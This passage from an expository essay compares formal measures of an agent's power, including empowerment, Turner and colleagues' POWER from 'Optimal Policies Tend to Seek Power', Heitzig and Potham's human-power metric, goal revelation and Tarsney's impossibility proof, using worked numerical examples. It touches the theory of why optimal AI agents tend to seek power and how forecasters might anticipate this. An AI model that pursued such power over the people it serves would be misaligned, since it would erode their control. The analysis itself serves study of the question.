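Information theorists call this maximum the *capacity* of the channel, which here runs from the agent's actions to its later sensor readings. Capacity describes what the agent could do, even if the agent never behaves in the way that achieves the maximum. For the lever, equal probabilities already achieve the maximum, so the operator's empowerment is 0.53 bits. Jung, Polani and Stone (2010), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, describe empowerment as the logarithm of the *effective* number of states an agent can bring about. For the lever this number is 2^0.53, or about 1.4, compared with 2 for a lever that always works and 1 for a lever that does nothing.

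### A hundred buttons

The difference between mutual information and its maximum can be large. Suppose a panel has 100 buttons, 99 of which ring the same bell while the last one opens a door. If someone presses a button at random, the bell rings 99% of the time. The result follows from the button, so H(S|A) is 0, and the mutual information is just the uncertainty about the result. Using natural logarithms, which give units called *nats* (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), this is

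−0.99 × ln 0.99 − 0.01 × ln 0.01 ≈ 0.056 nats.

At capacity, the person opens the door half the time, and empowerment is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, or exactly 1 bit, as it should be for someone who can bring about either of two results. The other 98 bell buttons add nothing, because duplicate actions don't affect empowerment.

The usual way to find the maximum is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which repeatedly shifts probability towards actions whose results differ most from the average result. For the panel, one step is enough if all buttons start out equally likely. The door then opens with probability 0.01, and pressing the door button makes this result 100 times as likely. The algorithm therefore multiplies that button's probability by 100, giving 1. It multiplies each bell button's probability by 1/0.99, so the bell buttons' probabilities also total 1. After rescaling, the door button has probability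 ½ and the bell buttons share the other ½.

When every action has a definite result, as on the panel, the agent does best by making all the reachable results equally likely. With N reachable results, empowerment is log₂ N, so it ranks menus of guaranteed outcomes exactly as Pattanaik and Xu's count does.

The two measures can disagree when outcomes depend partly on chance. Suppose Carol's sensors register which job she gets, if any, and each of her plans counts as an action.

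| Carol's position | Outcomes she can make certain | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| before she decides | 1 | 1 bit |
| after she stays | 1 | 0 bits |
| after she resigns | 0 | ½ bit |

If she resigns, half the time she ends up with no job, whatever she plans. The other half of the time she gets whichever job she prefers, so her choice carries ½ bit on average. Empowerment ranks resigning above staying, as a forecaster should. Counting options gives the opposite ranking, and inclusion doesn't rank the two at all.

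If sensors register the final outcome, empowerment depends only on the option set. Enlarging the set never lowers empowerment, because the agent can keep using its old plans, but doesn't always raise it. Carol has 1 bit before deciding with or without her old employer's promise to take her back, since even without it she can choose between the old job and an outcome that is never the old job. Yet a random agent is more likely than not to accept the promise if it is free. The well-connected friend who can raise the probability of any outcome from ⅓ to 0.4 provides only 0.014 bits, but every agent that isn't indifferent between the outcomes would accept the friend's help. The number of bits is therefore a poor guide to how many agents would want an extra option.

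### What empowerment picks out

The first demonstration used a maze on a 10 × 10 grid. At each step, the agent could move in one of four directions or stay put, and walls blocked some moves. Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment over five steps, which allows 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences of actions. Salge and colleagues report values from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, so the agent could reach 11 cells from the worst positions and 46 from the best. Cells with high empowerment tended to be closer on average to the rest of the maze, including parts more than five steps away. Salge and colleagues add that nobody knows in general when such a local calculation reveals something about the whole environment. It can't if the rules change just beyond the steps that the calculation covers.

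Jung and colleagues calculated the empowerment of a simulated taxi on a 5 × 5 grid, looking three actions ahead. The taxi could pick up and drop off a passenger, and its moves didn't always go as intended. Its empowerment was higher in the middle of the grid than in the corners. It also increased near a waiting passenger or, if the passenger was in the taxi, near the destination. A taxi programmed to deliver passengers would go to these same places, although the calculation didn't include that goal. But moving the passenger was the only thing this taxi could do besides driving around. If the grid had contained a row of useless switches that the taxi could flip, empowerment would have increased near those too.

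An agent's empowerment also depends on what it senses. Klyubin and colleagues put a box that the agent could push in the middle of an open grid. When the agent sensed only its own position, its empowerment was the same everywhere. When it also sensed the box's position, its empowerment was higher near the box, although it could do the same things as before. An agent whose actions have large effects that it never observes may therefore have zero empowerment. Replacing the sensor reading with the full state of the environment measures what agents can bring about, whether or not they notice it. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, recommend reporting this "state empowerment" separately.

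Most calculations also assume that the agent fixes its sequence of actions in advance. Suppose a coin lies under a cup, equally likely to show heads or tails. Someone who must decide without looking whether to turn it over has 0 bits of influence over which side it ends up showing, but someone who may look first can choose the side and so has 1 bit. Salge and colleagues expected such feedback to make little difference in most scenarios, but here it accounts for all of the agent's influence. Strategies in a decision tree can depend on what the agent has observed, so a measure based on option sets has to allow for feedback.

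### Horizons and paths

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* raises three objections to empowerment in an appendix. The first is that the choice of how many steps ahead to look is arbitrary. In the maze, with a horizon of one step, a cell in a tiny room can score the same as one in an open field, as long as the nearest walls are more than one step away. With a horizon of 100 steps, the agent can reach all 100 cells from anywhere, so every position scores log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an agent that can do everything from everywhere has no reason to prefer one position to another.

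The choice is less arbitrary if the agent has a deadline or is known to be impatient. Turner and colleagues' measure, POWER, uses a discount rate, which sets how much less the agent cares about later rewards. But an observer who knows an agent's deadline or discount rate already knows something about what it wants.

The second objection is that empowerment may not converge as the horizon grows. Suppose a courier chooses one of two villages to visit on every odd-numbered day and returns to the depot on every even-numbered day. When she is at the depot, her empowerment is 1 bit if the horizon is an odd number of days and 0 if it is even. It therefore alternates forever as the horizon grows, although her situation gets no better or worse.

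The third objection concerns control over the path. Suppose Iris and Jack are each taking a two-day trip, spending the first night on the coast or in the mountains and the second in Porto or Madrid. Iris's ticket lets her travel from the coast only to Porto, and from the mountains only to Madrid. Jack can go from either place to either city. Each can reach two places on the first night and two on the second, so each has 1 bit of empowerment at both horizons. But only Jack can spend the first night on the coast and the second in Madrid.

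Turner and colleagues suggest fixing this by measuring the capacity between an agent's actions and the whole sequence of states that follows. Iris can bring about two sequences and Jack four, so she has 1 bit and he has 2. This also helps with the courier, who gains 1 bit with every trip to a village. Her total grows without limit, but her average settles at ½ bit per day. Klyubin and colleagues had already mentioned a related variant, *interleaved* empowerment, which includes sensor readings taken before some of the actions.

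The repair works only if the sequence leaves out some of what the agent does. Salge and colleagues warn that if an agent's sensors record every action it has taken, every sequence of actions leads to a different reading. In the maze, all 3,125 sequences would count separately, giving the agent 11.6 bits of empowerment in every cell, including the dead ends. The same would happen in Gallow's "grand world" decisions, where outcomes record the agent's choices. Empowerment would then measure how many things the agent could try, even if none of them had any effect beyond being recorded.

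### Splitting one outcome into many

Dividing A into four versions put Ann ahead of Bob on a count of outcomes, and empowerment has the same weakness. Suppose Bob can paint his door blue, green or red, and the shop then starts stocking several shades of red that only a laboratory instrument can tell apart. The last column gives the share of the time he must choose red to reach the maximum in the definition of empowerment.

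| Shades of red | Outcomes | Empowerment | Share of red at the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.58 bits | 33% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 bits | 50% |
| 6 | 8 | 3 bits | 75% |
| 30 | 32 | 5 bits | 94% |
| 1,022 | 1,024 | 10 bits | 99.8% |

A neighbour who can choose between seven clearly different colours has 2.81 bits, which is less than Bob has once the shop stocks six shades of red. Thorstad's Dreamland would score higher than both because it offers a vast number of ways to count sheep.

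Empowerment has one advantage over counting possible results, because only differences that the agent can control raise it. If the shop picks one of 30 shades at random whenever Bob asks for red, there are still 32 possible results, but his empowerment stays at 1.58 bits. The random shade makes the result more uncertain, but knowing what Bob asked for removes none of that added uncertainty. Unfortunately, agents can control many differences they don't care about, such as exactly where on a table they put down a cup.

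The problem arises with the independence axiom in Pattanaik and Xu's framework, where a menu with only a bicycle offers as much choice as a menu with only a red car. Under the axiom, the two menus must remain equal after a blue car is added to both. But a bicycle and a blue car seem to offer more choice than two cars that differ only in colour, so how much an option adds depends on which options are already on the menu.

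### Proposals for dividing outcomes

One response is to weight the options. Foster describes a version of counting in which each option has a fixed weight and a menu's score is the sum of those weights. This can give less weight to terrible options, but it doesn't solve the problem of the two cars, because the blue car should add a lot to a menu with only a bicycle and very little to a menu with a red car.

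The weights therefore need to depend on how similar the options are. Foster cites a 1993 proposal by Klemisch-Ahlert to consider the characteristics of options, or how dissimilar they are, instead of their number. Suppose the first option scores 1 and each new option adds its difference from the most similar option already on the menu, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the two cars differ by 0.05, they score 1.05, while the bicycle and the blue car score 2. If each further shade of red adds 0.001, Bob's 32 outcomes score 3.029, which is close to the 3 that most people would give him.

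These numbers are difficult to find without using anyone's goals. *Ian Carter's non-evaluative theory of freedom and diversity* explains that both sides in the debate over measuring freedom accept that, other things being equal, a more diverse set of freedoms offers more freedom overall. Diversity seems to depend on whether options differ *significantly*, which is a judgement about value. The article disputes Carter's argument that a purely empirical measure can meet this challenge. Physical distance is an empirical measure of difference, but it often fails to match what people care about. Votes for two rival candidates may differ by a few centimetres in where a pencil mark is placed, while kicking a pile of leaves moves far more matter without changing anything most people would mind.

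Another response is to measure outcomes at a fixed precision. Continuous quantities require some such limit. Jung and colleagues note that if every action leads to an exact and distinct position, empowerment is always at its maximum, so they add a little random noise to their simulations, which has the same effect as limiting the precision of the sensors. Takahashi and Hayashi propose that researchers choose a resolution, report it and use it for every system they compare.

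This works well when the systems control the same kind of thing. Someone who can set a slider anywhere along two metres has 1 bit more than someone whose slider is one metre long, whether we count positions in centimetres or millimetres. It works less well when they control different things. Suppose Kate has the one-metre slider and Leo can hang any one of 200 paintings on a wall. If we count slider positions in centimetres, Kate has about 100 options, fewer than Leo. If we count them in millimetres, she has about 1,000, more than Leo. Each comparison uses a single resolution for the slider, and neither resolution is more correct.

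The most promising goal-free answer is to count two outcomes as different if the agent's own sensors can tell them apart. Bob's shades of red then count as one outcome. For animals, this may also exclude many differences that don't matter to them. Salge and colleagues argue that perception uses resources and that evolution should remove senses an organism doesn't need, such as sight in fish that live in permanent darkness. When Klyubin and colleagues evolved simulated sensors to maximise empowerment, they applied a small penalty for each sensor to avoid useless additions. But if sensors pick out useful distinctions because evolution has fitted them to an organism's needs, those distinctions depend indirectly on the organism's needs.

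The designer or analyst usually chooses an artificial agent's sensors. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, use empowerment to distinguish low, intermediate and high degrees of agency in a simulated agent. Their maze has only four possible observations, so no agent, however capable, could score more than 2 bits on a single observation. Scores can be compared between agents in the same maze, but not with scores from a maze whose designer distinguished 400 observations.

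An observer could instead use a prior under which nearly all agents value all shades of red equally. Another 1,021 shades would then hardly improve what Bob can expect to achieve, but the prior would no longer be symmetric.

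## Average success across many possible goals

An observer with a prior over goals can measure power in a way that draws on both of its meanings. For each goal the agent might have, the observer works out the best the agent could do if it had that goal. Averaging these numbers, weighted by the prior, gives a measure of power that doesn't depend on the agent's actual goal:

average success(t) = the average, over utility functions u drawn from the prior, of the highest expected utility of any lottery in L(t).

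Suppose the observer thinks that each of Carol's three outcomes is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. If she stays in her job, her average success is ½. If she resigns, half the time she ends up with no job, which is worth ½ on average. The other half of the time she takes the better of two jobs, which is worth 2/3 on average. Her average success is ½ × ½ + ½ × 2/3 = 7/12, or about 0.58, so resigning gives her more power. Every other prior that meets Tarsney's conditions gives the same ranking, because the better of two outcomes is worth more on average than a single outcome. Inclusion and its looser variants can't rank these two choices.

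Average success also reflects gains that empowerment misses. With the same prior, the old employer's promise to take Carol back raises her average success by about 0.01 but adds nothing to her empowerment. The well-connected friend's help raises her average success by 0.025.

### Choosing a menu before knowing one's tastes

Economists arrived at this idea by studying people who are unsure what they themselves will want. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered someone who chooses a menu now and will pick one item from it later. If she already knows what she will want, a menu is only as good as its best item, so combining two menus never gives her anything better than both. Kreps wanted to explain why people may still strictly prefer the combined menu. He gave conditions under which their choices look like those of someone who is uncertain about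 her future tastes and values a menu M at

V(M) = Σ over possible tastes s of the highest u_s(x) for any item x in M.

For example, Maya is booking a restaurant for tomorrow. She may want fish, which adds 0.6 to the sum if it is on the menu, or steak, which adds 0.4. A menu with both is worth 1 to her, more than either dish alone. The 0.6 could mean that she thinks she will want fish with probability 0.6 and would enjoy whichever dish she wants equally. It could also mean that the two tastes are equally likely but she would enjoy fish one and a half times as much. *Conditional Preference for Flexibility* (Sadowski, 2009) points out that models of this kind can't separate tastes from beliefs about tastes, and addresses the problem by letting the choice of menu vary with information the person receives.

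Very different tastes can also produce the same choices. Suppose Maya ranks all menus made from dishes A, B and C by their size. She may have three possible tastes, each for one dish only. Or she may have six, one for each ranking of the dishes, with values of 1, 0.4 and 0 for first, second and third place. In both cases larger menus have higher sums. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, removed most of this ambiguity by adding lotteries to the choices. Maya could then compare a menu of A and B with a menu of A and a coin toss between B and C. If she has the three tastes, she is indifferent because both menus are worth 2, but if she has the six, she prefers the menu of A and B, by 4.8 to 4.4. Dekel and colleagues also allow for people who sometimes prefer a smaller menu, as a dieter might prefer one without dessert.

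The menu may depend on chance. If Carol resigns, for example, she may get a choice between two jobs or no choice at all. Nehring (1999) studied preferences over such prospects and showed that people who maximise the expected value of their best choice prefer "more opportunities in expectation".

A forecaster can use the same sum but can't infer the weights from a person's choices, as economists do, because the forecaster needs them before seeing any choices.

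### Two kinds of uncertainty about an agent

The forecaster's weights are a prior over the agent's goals, as in Levinstein and Rushing's goal agnostic power. In their account, an observer also needs probabilities for which plans the agent will expect to work. Their example is someone who wants 100,000 followers on Twitter. This person could become famous for something else first, get rich and pay people to follow the account, learn to write scathing posts, or take over the world and force people to follow. The best plan depends on the person's abilities and quirks, so an observer who knows the goal exactly may still not know which resources would help.

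Levinstein and Rushing add that an observer's prior over goals doesn't matter to an AI system. Goal-agnostic power is therefore useful for forecasting what a system may do and preparing for it, but the system itself has no reason to maximise it.

### The definition of POWER

POWER, the measure in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, applies the same idea to a *Markov decision process*, a model in which an agent is always in one of finitely many states. At each step the agent takes an action, and its state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. A *reward function* R gives each state a number, the reward the agent receives whenever it is there. A reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as one now, where the *discount rate* γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much. The *optimal value* V*(s) is the largest expected total of discounted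 rewards the agent can achieve starting from state s.

The observer draws reward functions from a distribution D and calculates

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over R drawn from D, of [V*(s) − R(s)].

The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent is already there and can't change that. The weights on future rewards are γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). This total grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so without rescaling, a patient agent would seem to have enormous power in every state. Multiplying by the factor in front, (1 − γ)/γ, makes the weights add up to 1, so POWER is an average of future rewards. If every reward is between 0 and 1, so is POWER.

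Reward functions can't represent every goal. For example, if a traveller wants to visit each village exactly once, a reward function can represent her goal only if each state records which villages she has already visited.

### Three positions

Three small environments show how the formula works. In all of them, the reward for a day in each place is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

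The first is a locked room that the agent can never leave. The agent gets the same reward every day, so its POWER there is the average of one draw, ½.

Another example is a cabin with a lookout tower nearby. The agent can stay in the cabin as long as it likes, but it must return from the lookout after one day. If the cabin's reward c is at least as high as the lookout's reward l, the agent does best to stay in the cabin, for an average of c. Otherwise it does best to alternate between the two, for an average of (l + γc)/(1 + γ). Both cases fit the formula (m + γc)/(1 + γ), where m is the higher of the two rewards. Since m averages 2/3 and c averages ½, the POWER of being in the cabin is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

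The last position is a flat with two rooms. The agent can stay in either for as long as it likes, so it picks the better one and has a POWER of 2/3.

| Position | POWER | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked room | ½ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cabin | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Flat | 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The cabin is nearly as good as the flat for an impatient agent, because the agent cares mostly about tomorrow and can spend tomorrow wherever it likes. A patient agent gives more weight to later days, so having to leave the lookout every other day matters more to it.

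If the flat had k rooms, its POWER would be the average of the highest of k draws. The chance that all k draws are below x is xᵏ, so this average is k/(k + 1), which is 0.75 for three rooms, 0.91 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. The second room adds 0.17 and the hundredth only about 0.0001. The gains shrink this way because, under this distribution of rewards, one of the first few rooms is likely to be quite good already. If the agent instead wanted exactly one of a hundred rooms, and each was equally likely to be the one it wanted, every additional room would raise its average success by 0.01.

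POWER also gives sensible values in the cases where empowerment had problems. The courier who alternates between her depot and a choice of two villages is in the same position as the agent in the cabin, and her POWER at the depot tends to 7/12 as γ approaches 1. Iris, who must choose either the coast then Porto or the mountains then Madrid, has an average success of 0.617 per night if both nights count equally. Jack, who can choose each night separately, has an average of 0.667.

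The measure changes little when an agent makes a move it can easily undo. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can reach each other in one step with certainty, and rewards are between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. With γ at 0.9, the cabin has a POWER of 0.588 and the lookout 0.579, a difference of 0.009, well within the limit of 0.1. For a very patient agent, large changes in POWER therefore require moves it can't quickly reverse.

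POWER still depends on how finely outcomes are divided. If Bob's shop stocks 30 shades of red instead of one, and the observer treats the shades' values as independent, his average success rises from ¾ to 32/33.

### Changing the distribution, and what "most" means

So far the distribution has treated all places alike. An observer who is certain that the agent wants only to be in the locked room should give the room a POWER of 1 and the flat a POWER of 0. For any state in which the agent can remain, there is a distribution that gives that state the highest possible POWER, even if the agent can never do anything again once there.

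Turner and colleagues therefore compare states across many distributions. They start with one distribution and consider every version of it made by swapping which states get which rewards. One state has at least as much POWER as another *for most* distributions if, for any starting distribution, the first state has more POWER under at least as many versions as the second does. They compare this count to a vote.

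For example, suppose the rewards for the locked room and the two rooms of the flat are 1, 0.4 and 0 in some order. The locked room is the better choice in the two orders that give it the 1, and the flat is better in the other four. These counts stay the same even if an observer knows that the locked room is worth 1. The statement about most distributions is then still true, but it doesn't help the observer predict what this agent will do.

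Their theorem applies when the set of paths open from one state contains a relabelled copy of the paths open from another, ignoring paths that are never uniquely best for any reward function. Among the versions of the distribution that favour one of these states over the other, at least half favour the state with more options. The proof swaps labels to match each version that favours the state with fewer options to a version that favours the state with more. No two versions are matched to the same one.

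The vote gives each version equal weight, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be more likely in practice, since designers try to choose good reward functions. They also warn that results about pairs of states don't combine into a longer ranking. For example, suppose that one of five places (the locked room, the cabin, the lookout and the flat's two rooms) has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0. The cabin has at least as much POWER as the locked room in four of the five versions, and the flat has at least as much as the cabin in three. But both comparisons hold together in only two.

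### Agents that cannot find the best plan

Optimal value assumes that the agent always finds the best policy available. Buying the winning lottery ticket is one available policy, but it would be odd to say that everyone who can afford a ticket has the power to win.

Turner and colleagues handle such cases with a function that takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns the best policy the agent knows about. They use this policy's value in place of the optimal value. Their example is structured like two vending machines that accept an astronomical number of codes. On the left machine, half the codes dispense prize 1 and half dispense prize 2. On the right machine, one code dispenses prize 3, another dispenses prize 4, and all the others dispense prize 5. A customer can use only one machine, and only once.

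If the value of each prize is an independent uniform draw, the original measure gives ⅔ for the left machine and ¾ for the right one. But a customer who doesn't know the two special codes can only get prize 5 from the right machine, so his power there is ½, less than at the left machine. Before he chooses a machine, his power is ½ if he acts at random, ¾ once he knows how to get prizes 1, 2 and 5, and 5/6 if he also learns the special codes. So an agent can gain power by learning, even if its environment doesn't change.

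A decision tree can represent this customer without any new definition by treating the special codes as randomly chosen. His chance of getting prize 3 is then tiny. This works less well if the machine displays a large number and the special code is its prime factors. The customer then has all the information he needs and lacks only the ability to do the calculation, so there is no chance event for the tree to include.

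### Adding up the goals a person could attain

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed a measure of human power that also allows for imperfect decisions. They intended it for AI systems meant to protect people's power. In their model, a goal is a set of states, and a person attains it by reaching any of them. A person's *capability* C for a goal is the probability that they would attain it if they pursued it, reduced by a discount factor for each step it takes. This probability comes from a model of how people with that goal would behave, including their habits and mistakes.

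Their measure of a person's power is

I = log₂ (Σ over possible goals g of C(g)^ζ),

where the exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1. Someone who can attain any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits, as with empowerment. In the 2025 version, the authors described the logarithm as a somewhat arbitrary choice. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derived the formula from axioms:

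- *Neutrality*: only the capabilities matter, not which goals they belong to.
- *Monotonicity*: power increases continuously with the capability for each goal.
- *Independence*: a goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect which of them offers more power.
- *Unreachable goals*: adding a goal that the person can't attain changes nothing.
- *Reliability*: power increases if capability shifts from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, for example from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.3 and 0.7.
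- *Delay*: multiplying all capabilities by the same factor doesn't change how situations compare.
- *Composition*: if two situations don't affect each other, the person's power in both together is the sum of their power in each.

The first four axioms imply that one can rank situations by adding up some function f of the capabilities. The reliability axiom requires f to curve upwards, and the delay axiom then restricts it to powers with an exponent above 1. The composition axiom is the reason for taking the logarithm of the sum. If two situations are independent, the probability of attaining a goal in each is the product of the two probabilities, so the sums also multiply, and the logarithm turns their product into a sum.

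A separate set of axioms narrows down the possible definitions of capability but leaves more than one. Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest formula that satisfies the axioms, and they describe this choice as pragmatic.

### What the exponent does

The exponent determines how much worse it is to have many uncertain goals within reach than a few certain ones. The table below gives a person's power when there are four possible goals.

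| Situation | Chance of attaining each goal | ζ = 1 | ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice of all four | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Free choice of two | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Choice between two coin tosses | ½, ½, ½, ½ | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| One fixed result | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Pure chance | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 0 bits | −2 bits |

Heitzig and Potham favour an exponent of 2, partly because it makes the scale symmetrical. With four goals, full control scores 2 bits, a fixed result scores 0, and pure chance scores −2, as if nature had all the power instead of the person. This symmetry is a weak reason to think that 2 is correct.

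The choice of exponent ζ can reverse a ranking. If Carol stays in her job, her chances of the three outcomes are 0, 1 and 0, so her power is 0 bits for any exponent. If she resigns, she has a ½ chance of attaining whichever outcome she wants, so the sum is 3 × (½)^ζ. This is 1.5 when ζ is 1, which gives 0.58 bits, and 0.75 when ζ is 2, which gives −0.42 bits. Resigning gives her more power than staying if ζ is below log₂ 3, about 1.58, and less if ζ is above it. A random agent in Carol's place is more likely to resign, so a forecaster who uses an exponent of 2 will rank the two options wrongly.

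If an agent has one of N equally likely goals and either attains it or doesn't, then with an exponent of 1, the sum divided by N is the agent's average success. The reliability axiom rules out that exponent. Heitzig and Potham use an exponent above 1 because they want machines that reduce the uncertainty people face, a reason that doesn't apply to forecasting. They say one could also replace the plain sum with an expected value based on beliefs about a person's goals.

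Combined with a realistic model of behaviour, the exponent also limits how many options are worth having. Suppose Paul chooses from a menu of k items but sometimes makes mistakes, so that he picks the item he wants with probability e³/(e³ + k − 1). With two items, he picks the one he wants 95% of the time.

| Items on the menu | Paul gets what he wants | ζ = 1 | ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 2.1 bits | 1.8 bits |
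| 19 | 53% | 3.3 bits | 2.4 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 4.1 bits | 1.5 bits |

With an exponent of 2, his power is greatest at about 19 items. With an exponent of 1, it keeps rising as items are added, however often he makes mistakes, so his mistakes alone don't explain the drop after 19.

The result also depends on which goals are counted. If the only goals are the four single outcomes, Ann has 0 bits and Bob has 1.58. If every combination of outcomes, such as "A or B", also counts as a goal, there are 15 goals. Ann can attain the eight that include A, and Bob can attain all except A alone. Ann then has 3 bits and Bob has 3.81, so Bob's lead is about half as large. Heitzig and Potham recognise that the choice of goals can distort the measure. One alternative they suggest is to make every state its own goal, but then the result depends on how the model divides up states.

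### From attaining goals to having influence

Average success and empowerment often agree. Heitzig and Potham prove that their measure is never lower than empowerment when a person makes a single choice without mistakes, each outcome is a goal, and the exponent is 1. For example, the operator whose lever works nine times out of ten has log₂ (0.9 + 0.9) = 0.85 bits on their measure and 0.53 bits of empowerment.

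Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, connect the two through a third quantity. *Goal revelation* is the average number of bits an observer would learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. They prove that

floor set by attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from the person's actual actions ≤ empowerment.

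The floor comes from imagining an observer who guesses the goal by checking which one came true. This works if no course of events can satisfy two goals at once. If there are N equally likely goals and people attain theirs often, the guess is often right. A standard result in information theory, Fano's inequality, turns the observer's error rate e into a minimum amount of information:

floor = log₂ N − h(e) − e × log₂ (N − 1),

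where h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. If the guess does no better than chance, the floor is zero. With two goals and a 90% chance of attaining either, the floor is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

The middle inequality holds because a person's goal can affect events only through what the person does, so events can't reveal more about the goal than the actions carry. The last one holds because empowerment is the maximum over all possible ways of acting, and the person's actual behaviour is one of them. (Empowerment here covers the whole sequence of states and allows people to respond to what they see.)

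People who can attain their goals must therefore have some empowerment, but they can have a lot of empowerment without being able to attain any of their goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example with four goals and three time steps, in which an assistant can offer one of two sets of controls. One set is seven switches that don't affect any goal. At each step the person can flip one switch or do nothing, which makes 8³ = 512 possible sequences, or 9 bits of empowerment. The other is a set of working controls for the four goals. With these the person can attain one goal, at any of the three steps, or none, which makes 13 possible histories, or 3.7 bits, so an assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would offer the useless switches.

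High goal revelation doesn't guarantee success either. For example, a device might have two buttons, each of which brings about the result on its label 90% of the time and otherwise does nothing. An observer learns 0.9 bits about the user's goal. If someone swaps the wires without the user knowing, an observer who knows about the swap still learns 0.9 bits, but the user gets the wrong result 90% of the time and never the right one. Empowerment also stays the same.

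This example depends on the user not knowing about the swap. The user has the same options as before, and could press the other button after noticing the change. The original POWER measure would therefore stay the same, since it assumes the user follows the best policy. Heitzig and Potham's measure falls because it uses a model of what the person would actually do. The version of POWER for agents that don't know the best policy also falls.

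For goals that overlap, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove another lower bound on goal revelation. It requires only how often people attain the goal they are pursuing, on average, and the average share of all possible goals that comes true. If these are 80% and 20%, goal revelation is at least 1.2 bits. Someone with records of what people wanted and what happened could estimate both averages without working out how those people would have done with other goals.

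### How often the measures agree

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each to compare the quantities in environments that weren't designed to separate them. In each state, a person made one choice among eight actions. Each action could lead to any of five outcomes, with randomly drawn probabilities. Each outcome was a possible goal, and the person always took the action most likely to achieve their goal. The exponent was 1.

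All the inequalities held in each of the 50,000 states. On average, a state had 0.585 bits of empowerment, 0.497 bits of goal revelation and a floor of 0.274 bits. Fully revealing the goal would have taken 2.32 bits. Chance in the outcomes caused most of the shortfall, but in a third of the states, two or more goals also required the same action, so nobody could have told them apart.

With these settings, the floor ranks states in the same order as average success. Its rank correlation with empowerment (Kendall's τ) was 0.58, so the two measures ordered about 79% of pairs of states the same way. Empowerment and goal revelation ordered about 88% of pairs the same way and ranked the same state highest in 57.8% of environments. Two random picks from 50 states would match only 2% of the time, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues somewhat understate the agreement when they compare this last figure to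 a coin flip.

The correlation between empowerment and goal revelation was lower in environments with more actions and outcomes. It was 0.86 with four actions and three outcomes, and 0.70 with twelve actions and eight outcomes. Both figures come from favourable conditions, because every outcome was something the person might want and no controls had the wrong labels. In an environment with many switches that nobody cares about, the correlation could disappear.

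## Whether one complete ranking is possible

Although the numerical measures often agree, Tarsney proves that no complete ranking, one that orders every pair of situations, is weakly convergent. A ranking must be at least weakly convergent to help a forecaster, meaning that random agents are never more likely to choose the lower-ranked situation under any prior that meets the three ignorance conditions (symmetry, regularity and no chance of complete indifference). The proof needs only one pair of situations.

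### Excluding one city or favouring one

Suppose Rosa can join one of two departments, E and F, each of which will post her to Lima, Oslo or Seoul. Department E lets her exclude one city and then tosses a coin between the other two. Department F lets her name a favourite, which she gets with probability 3/5, and each of the other two has probability 1/5.

Rescaling an agent's utilities to run from 0 to 1 doesn't affect its choices, so let her favourite city be worth 1 to her, her last choice 0, and her second choice m. Her best expected utility is then ½ + m/2 in E and 3/5 + m/5 in F.

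| Rosa's goals | m | E | F | She joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any city but one will do | 1 | 1 | 4/5 | E |
| Only one city will do | 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 | F |
| Second choice is a third as good as the favourite | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | either |

If she joins F instead of E, the probability of her second choice falls by 30 percentage points, while that of her favourite rises by 10 and that of her last choice rises by 20. She therefore prefers E if m is more than 1/3 and F if it is less.

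None of Tarsney's four relations, which compare option sets by inclusion, ranks the two departments. Rosa can rule out Oslo in E but not in F, and she can give Oslo a probability of 3/5 in F but at most ½ in E. Relabelling the cities doesn't help, because each department treats them alike and so its option set stays the same.

### The proof

One observer might put 99% of the prior very close to the three utility functions that value two cities at 1 and the other at 0, split equally among the three, and spread the remaining 1% evenly over all other utility functions. Another might do the same with the three utility functions that value one city at 1 and the others at 0. Both priors meet the ignorance conditions, but Rosa joins E with a probability of at least 99% under the first and joins F with a probability of at least 99% under the second.

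A complete ranking must rank E above F, F above E, or the two equal. Ranking E higher gives the wrong prediction under the second observer's prior, and ranking F higher gives the wrong prediction under the first observer's. Ranking them equal predicts that Rosa is equally likely to join either department, which is wrong under both priors. So no complete ranking is even weakly convergent.

We can make the probability that Rosa joins E any number strictly between 0 and 1 by mixing the two priors and concentrating them further. The ignorance conditions therefore imply nothing about her choice except that she is not certain to join either department.

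The proof also works for any larger number of outcomes. With 100 cities, Tarsney's version of E excludes one and gives the other 99 equal chances, while F gives one city a probability of 3/102 and the rest 1/102 each. An agent that dislikes only one city gets 1 from E and about 0.99 from F, but an agent that wants only one city is almost three times as likely to get it from F as from E.

### What the numerical measures give

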